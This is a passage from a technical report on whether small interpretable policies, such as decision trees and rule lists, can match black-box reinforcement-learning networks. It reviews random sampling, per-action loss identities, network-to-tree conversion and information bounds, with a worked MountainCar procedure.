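Two recent studies use the idea of a Rashomon set for policies. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) studies policies for video streaming, which choose the picture quality as the connection speed changes. It trains a decision tree to imitate a black-box teacher and runs the tree in a simulated video player to produce a data set of realistic states and actions. An existing algorithm, TreeFARMS, then lists the small trees that fit this data set nearly as well as the best one. Because the trees are selected for how well they copy actions, the set would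 leave out a tree that chooses different qualities but gives viewers an equally good picture, and it could include a tree that copies most actions correctly but fails in a few important states.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the set differently. Policies in their set must have learned from the same data and behave identically, visiting the same states with the same probabilities and taking the same actions there. They must also differ internally, for example in which features most influence their actions. Because chance can make the same policy succeed on one run and fail on the next, Gross and colleagues use a model checker to compare policies. This program works out every possible course of events and its probability.

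Their example is a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each from a different random start. In the model checker, 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed all five jobs, although many of them ranked the features differently. Gross and colleagues then tested five of these networks with more jobs. With seven jobs, the networks' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. With ten jobs, a taxi that could choose any action that at least one of the five networks would take could still be certain to complete them all.

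These results matter for explaining networks, because two networks can behave identically and still have different explanations. They don't provide the test needed for challenge 10.2, and Gross and colleagues don't claim they do. All 100 policies are neural networks, so the experiment includes no simple class. The figure of 82 out of 100 measures how reliably the networks learned from a complete list of correct actions, not the share of all policies that are good.

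The definition also leaves out the policies that a modeller most needs to find, those that earn the same return by acting differently. The two optimal one-test trees in the four-cell grid have the same return but take different actions in two cells, so they can't belong to the same set. All members of a set behave the same way, so a small tree can belong only if it reproduces that behaviour in every state the agent reaches. Whether a small tree can do this depends only on the behaviour, so finding more networks that act the same way would not make such a tree more likely to exist.

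## Checks a modeller can run before searching

A modeller can prove that a readable policy matches the black box by finding one, using any method. To prove that none exists, the modeller needs an upper bound on the return of every policy in the class, and that bound must be below the black box's return minus the tolerance ε. Exact solvers produce such bounds for small problems, and theorems provide them for a few families, such as the digit-shift problem, but for most problems nobody has a useful bound.

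A proof that a matching policy exists also stays valid if the modeller adds features or allows larger trees, because the larger class still contains that policy. A proof that none exists covers only the original class, so a match might exist once the modeller adds one more feature or one more level of tests.

Several checks take much less work than an upper bound. Most of them can prove existence or change the odds, but can't prove absence.

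### Drawing policies at random

The simplest check is to draw policies from the class at random and see whether any of them works. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this with small neural networks on five standard control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, ran each network for 20 episodes without training, and recorded its average score. They tried 10,000 networks of each of three designs: linear with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two such layers. The whole experiment took under 20 hours on one 32-core machine.

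The table gives the best average score for each design. In MountainCar, the agent must drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and in Acrobot it must swing up a two-part arm.

| Task | Pass mark | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Time for the linear networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 minutes |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 90 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 96.1 | 30 minutes |
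| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 | 49 minutes |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 | 4 hours |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 | 53 minutes |

On CartPole, more than 3% of the linear networks passed. If a share p of policies is good, the chance that N draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so at 3% a modeller needs about 100 draws for a 95% chance of success. The passing networks are also easy to read. A linear CartPole network computes a score for each of the two pushes and takes the higher, so only the difference between the scores matters, and four numbers describe the whole policy. *CDT* (2020), which presents a method for training trees on combined features, gives an even shorter rule: push left if wθ + θ′ is negative and right otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle, θ′ is its angular velocity and w is a constant.

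A run without any success is harder to interpret. If at least 0.03% of policies were good, the chance of missing them all in 10,000 draws would be at most about 5% (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). No success in 10,000 draws therefore puts the share of good policies below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. No success in 100,000 draws would lower this limit to about 0.003%.

A share that small can still leave plenty of good policies. The 16-state Frozenlake grid has about 10¹⁰ trees of depth 3, and 0.03% of them is about 3 million. If only one were good, 10,000 random draws would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The control tasks also have good policies that random sampling did not find. None of the 30,000 random networks passed on MountainCar, but the program that Verma and colleagues tuned with a logic solver did. On Pendulum, VIPER's 16-leaf trees scored far above the best random network.

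The result also depends on how the modeller samples policies. Oller and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that add a constant to the input of each unit. On MountainCar with continuous force, the best score for two hidden layers dropped from 96.1 to 74.2, below the pass mark. Yet the networks that passed before also belong to this larger class, because the constants can all be zero. A modeller who sampled 10,000 policies from the larger class would have missed them.

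How hard a task is for randomly drawn policies is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a learning algorithm. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, measured both on 12 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.139. They propose a better measure, based on the same kind of sampling, that estimates how much a policy's parameters help predict whether a run will be close to the best possible. It had a correlation of 0.807 with the average score of the learning algorithms. A task scores high if some random policies reliably succeed and others reliably fail, because a learner can then tell them apart. The measure predicts whether training will be easy, but not how good the best small tree is. Furuta and colleagues say its biggest limitation is that it depends on the distribution the policies are sampled from.

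A search that builds on its best draws can do much better than random draws with little extra computation. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) start with random lists of if-then rules, then repeatedly alter and recombine the best ones. The user sets the maximum number of rules. They report that a run takes seconds on standard control tasks, and that the lists perform comparably to deep networks on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. Random draws had failed on the last two.

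### What each wrong action costs

The 92% theorem for the digit-shift problem relied on an identity that adds up what each action of a simple policy loses:

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here π* is an optimal policy, V* and Q* are its values, and the average is over the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … the agent reaches when it follows the simple policy π. Each term is the value lost by taking one action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

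The proof takes a few lines. Q*(sₜ, π(sₜ)) is the expected reward at step t plus γ times the optimal value of the next state. Each term in the sum is therefore, on average,

V*(sₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ

After discounting, the γV* term from each step cancels the V* term from the next. This leaves V*(s₀) minus the sum of the discounted rewards. The average of V*(s₀) is the optimal return, and the average of the sum is J(π). Bastani and colleagues prove an undiscounted version for a fixed number of steps.

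The identity also holds if the black box and its values replace the optimal policy and its values. The left-hand side is then the shortfall that a modeller wants to keep below ε. Some terms on the right-hand side can then be negative, because the simple policy may choose a better action than the black box.

Suppose a black box scores 1,000 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, without discounting, and a small tree takes a worse action in 100 of those steps. The tree falls short by 2 points if each worse action reduces the score by 0.02 points, and by 500 if each reduces it by 5. The tree agrees with the black box 90% of the time in both cases, so a modeller can't use the agreement rate to tell a policy that nearly matches the black box from one that loses half the reward.

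The modeller must calculate losses along the simple policy's own path. In the four-cell grid, the copy that gets stuck in the top-right cell loses 0.99 each time it hits the wall. The optimal tree makes about 0.4975 discounted visits to this cell, which gives an estimated total loss of 0.49. The copy makes 49.75 discounted visits, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

To run the check, the modeller collects states from the black box's runs, adds some that the black box reaches after a few random actions, and estimates how much return each action would lose in each state. Some black boxes already come with estimates of Q. Otherwise the modeller has to restart the simulator in each state, try each action and let the black box finish the episode. With 1,000 states, three actions and 20 runs per action in each state, this takes 60,000 runs, which is enough to find large losses but not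 to measure small ones. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, 100 runs give a standard error of 1, but a standard error of 0.02 would take 250,000 runs for every state and action.

If many states have several actions that lose almost no return, a simpler policy can choose different actions from the black box and may still match it. The identity guarantees that a policy whose actions never lose more than δ falls short of the black box by at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 2 points, any tree whose actions lose at most 0.02 in every state it reaches is a match.

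If almost every state has only one acceptable action, a modeller can conclude very little about whether an interpretable policy can match a black-box one. In the XOR problem, the wrong action is equally harmful in every state, yet a tree with three tests makes no mistakes. A tree can also make a serious mistake in a state it seldom reaches without losing much overall performance, as in the slippery maze.

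Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use financial trading to explain why costs matter. Most of the time prices barely move, and buying or not buying makes little difference. At a few moments the price changes sharply, and a simple policy needs to act like the expert then. They prove a bound that needs only the expert's states, so a modeller could use saved records instead of a simulator:

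J(B) − J(π) ≤ C + γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

Here J(B) is the return of the black box (the expert), C is the total loss from the simple policy's actions in the states that the expert visits, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The second term allows for the simple policy visiting different states. The bound is far too cautious to serve as a test for trees. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but D² is multiplied by 495,000. If a tree disagrees with a deterministic expert in even one state, D is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Dispoto and colleagues use the two terms as a training objective for simple policies, and report that this can beat plain copying, particularly on the trading task.

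### Using equally good actions to shorten rules

In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues use the same idea to shorten rule lists. Their network gives each action a probability. They treat every action with at least 90% of the top action's probability as equally good, and let the rule learner choose whichever of these allows one rule to cover more states. On an artificial data set with two labels, this reduced the list from seven rules to three.

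Another test used a Mario game in which the agent collects red coins and avoids others. The first list had ten rules, seven of which selected jumping. It earned little reward because Mario must also move right to finish the level. A version of the method that accepted only the network's top action produced a longer list that did about as badly.

Coppens and colleagues then ran the network again, recorded each state where a rule disagreed with it, and added more specific rules for those states. The new list scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes, but it was much longer, and the one added rule they print has seven conditions. Accepting equally good actions had therefore shortened the list, but the short list did not perform well. The network's probabilities are only a proxy for the losses in return that appear in the identity, and the rule learner maximises the number of states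 it gets right, regardless of how much return each mistake loses.

### Measuring the complexity of the black box

A modeller who already has a trained network can measure how complicated it is. If the network is equivalent to a small tree, an interpretable policy can match it, because the tree will earn the same return.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network of ReLU units into a tree whose tests are weighted sums of the inputs. The network has to choose from a list of actions by taking the one with the highest score. The conversion works as follows:

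1. All possible inputs start in one region.
2. If some unit is active in one part of a region and inactive in another, the tree splits the region there.
3. Once no unit can switch within a region, the scores are linear formulas, and the tree splits the region wherever a different action takes the lead.
4. A region where the same action always has the highest score becomes a leaf.

The method uses linear programs to check whether each split is possible, so it creates no branches that no input can reach. It converted every network that Chang and colleagues tried on MountainCar and CartPole in less than a minute. Their upper bound on tree size grows polynomially with network width, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers, so the method suits problems with few inputs.

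Even their smallest example, a network with one hidden unit, produces a larger tree than necessary. The network takes action 1 if an input is at most 0.001 and action 3 otherwise. Its hidden unit switches on at 0, so the exact tree has one leaf for inputs up to 0, another for inputs between 0 and 0.001, and a third for the rest. The first two leaves give the same action, so a single test at 0.001 would be enough.

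Merging such leaves helps, but the bigger problem is that a different policy may be far simpler and equally good, as with dtControl's exact tree for 3D navigation. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) reports a similar contrast on MountainCar. A network with two hidden layers of ten units had a penalty of 41.0 and, written as a formula, would have a complexity of 1,581 on the study's scale. Ten runs of a search that changed and recombined formulas, as BASIL does with rules, reached a median penalty of 41.8 at complexities of 5 or more. A modeller who judged the task by the network would have overestimated the complexity needed by a factor of about 300.

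Another measure is how often a run crosses from one linear region of a ReLU network to another. Cohan and colleagues label each region with a string that has a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. They join the successive states of a run with straight lines and count how often the string changes along those lines. This requires only the network's weights and a few recorded runs.

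The number of regions crossed depends heavily on the network and its training. Larger networks cross more regions, even on the same robot. Cohan and colleagues also trained new networks to copy trained HalfCheetah networks of the same designs. The copies earned similar returns but crossed significantly fewer regions.

A linear policy has only one region, so it never crosses a border. The best linear policy that Mania and colleagues found for the HalfCheetah robot scored 6,722. The best of the 90 networks that Cohan and colleagues trained for it with PPO scored 6,679 after two million steps. The versions of the task may differ, and the linear policy probably had more training, but a high count doesn't show that the robot needs a complicated policy. A very low count is more useful because it means that the network is almost linear along its path. The modeller can then read off the formula from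 the region the network uses most and run that formula as a policy.

### Information between state and action

Another possible measure is how much information the policy's actions carry about the state. Lai and Gershman study the trade-off between this information and reward in people, under the name policy compression. In symbols, the information is

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions in bits, which measures how unpredictable the next action is to someone who can't see the state. H(A | S) is the unpredictability that remains for someone who can. It can't be negative, and H(A) is highest when all the actions are equally common, so

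I(S; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of actions)

With two actions, the mutual information between state and action is at most 1 bit. If the policy is deterministic, H(A | S) is zero and the mutual information equals H(A), which the modeller can estimate in seconds by counting how often the black box takes each action.

The measure does not reflect how complicated the borders between the actions are. In the digit-shift problem with H = 20, the optimal policy has more than two million pieces but carries at most 1 bit, because it has only two actions. A tree that takes one action below ½ and the other above it also carries 1 bit if the states are evenly spread.

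A modeller can still use information to rule out some very small trees. A tree with L leaves uses at most L different actions, so it carries at most log₂ L bits. If every policy within ε of the black box needs more bits than that, no tree with L leaves can match it. This bound holds for the whole class of trees with L leaves, but it is weak. A policy's information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the argument can't rule out trees with at least as many leaves as there are actions. On CartPole, which has two actions, it can rule out only the tree with no tests. For sepsis, with 25 combinations of doses, the limit is about 4.6 bits, so the argument can't rule out depth-5 trees as a class, since they can have up to 32 leaves.

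A low value suggests trying a policy that always takes the same action. For example, if a policy with two actions carries only 0.1 bits of information, it already takes one of them about 99% of the time. But the remaining 1% may include the decisions that affect reward most, such as those made during sharp price changes in trading.

### An ordered procedure, applied to MountainCar

The following order was put together for this report, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The modeller starts with the checks that take the least effort and stops as soon as a policy passes. The results come from different MountainCar studies, whose set-ups may differ slightly.

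1. **Fix the question.** The inputs are the car's position and velocity, and the class consists of decision trees of depth 3 and short programs. The black box is the network from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, which scored −101. The tolerance is 9 points, so a policy passes at −110, the standard mark.
2. **Look for a theorem.** The car has to drive away from the goal to gain speed, so the best action doesn't rise steadily with its position. Its engine has limited power and gravity makes its motion nonlinear, so the result for linear systems doesn't apply either. The modeller has no guarantee and moves on.
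3. **Draw policies at random.** None of Oller and colleagues' 10,000 linear networks passed. The best scored −120.2, and only about ten scored above −144. Good linear policies are therefore rare under this way of drawing, but the best draw came close enough to make a proper search worthwhile.
4. **Measure the cost of actions.** Each step costs one point, so a policy can waste nine steps per climb. Many slightly late pushes could fit within this, but a push that makes the car miss the top and swing back again might use up the whole allowance. These are the states to give the most weight. If the modeller has trained several black boxes by now, their agreement is weak evidence too.
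5. **Search with several methods and sizes.** Imitating the network produced a tree that scored −102, but it used up to 340 leaves, so it is outside the class. Verma and colleagues' program scored −108.06 when a logic solver tuned its numbers, which passes. A modeller who had tuned the same language only with Bayesian optimisation would have seen a failure.
6. **Look for an upper bound if nothing passes.** With a tolerance of 5 points, the program would fail and the question would still be open. MountainCar is deterministic, so the exhaustive search by Demirović and colleagues can settle it for trees of depth 3, at least for a chosen list of thresholds and starting positions. With 20 thresholds per sensor, their search took about seven minutes.

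On this task the last step is quick enough to run before the random draws. On a walking robot it is usually impossible, and after five failed steps the modeller can report only that nobody has found a match, and list the methods and sizes tried.

One way the procedure can mislead is that its answer depends on the benchmark in step 1. Verma and colleagues' program matches one network but falls 23 points short of their own.

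Luck can also produce a false match when the modeller tests many candidates. The scores of the 340-leaf tree had a standard deviation of 11 points. If a candidate's scores vary as much, its average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 2.5. A policy whose true score is −115 would pass the −110 threshold about once in 50 tries, and a batch of 10,000 such policies would produce around 200 false matches. Running the top-scoring candidate for another 1,000 episodes reduces the standard error to about 0.35 and removes nearly all of this risk.

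Failures can also mislead, because different methods often fail for the same reason. VIPER and DTPO both rely on a standard tree-building algorithm. If that algorithm chooses one test at a time, both can miss a tree like the one for XOR, so two failures are hardly stronger evidence than one. All the methods will also fail if the inputs lack the right feature, as with digit 21 in the digit-shift problem, and the modeller cannot use these checks to find out which feature to add.
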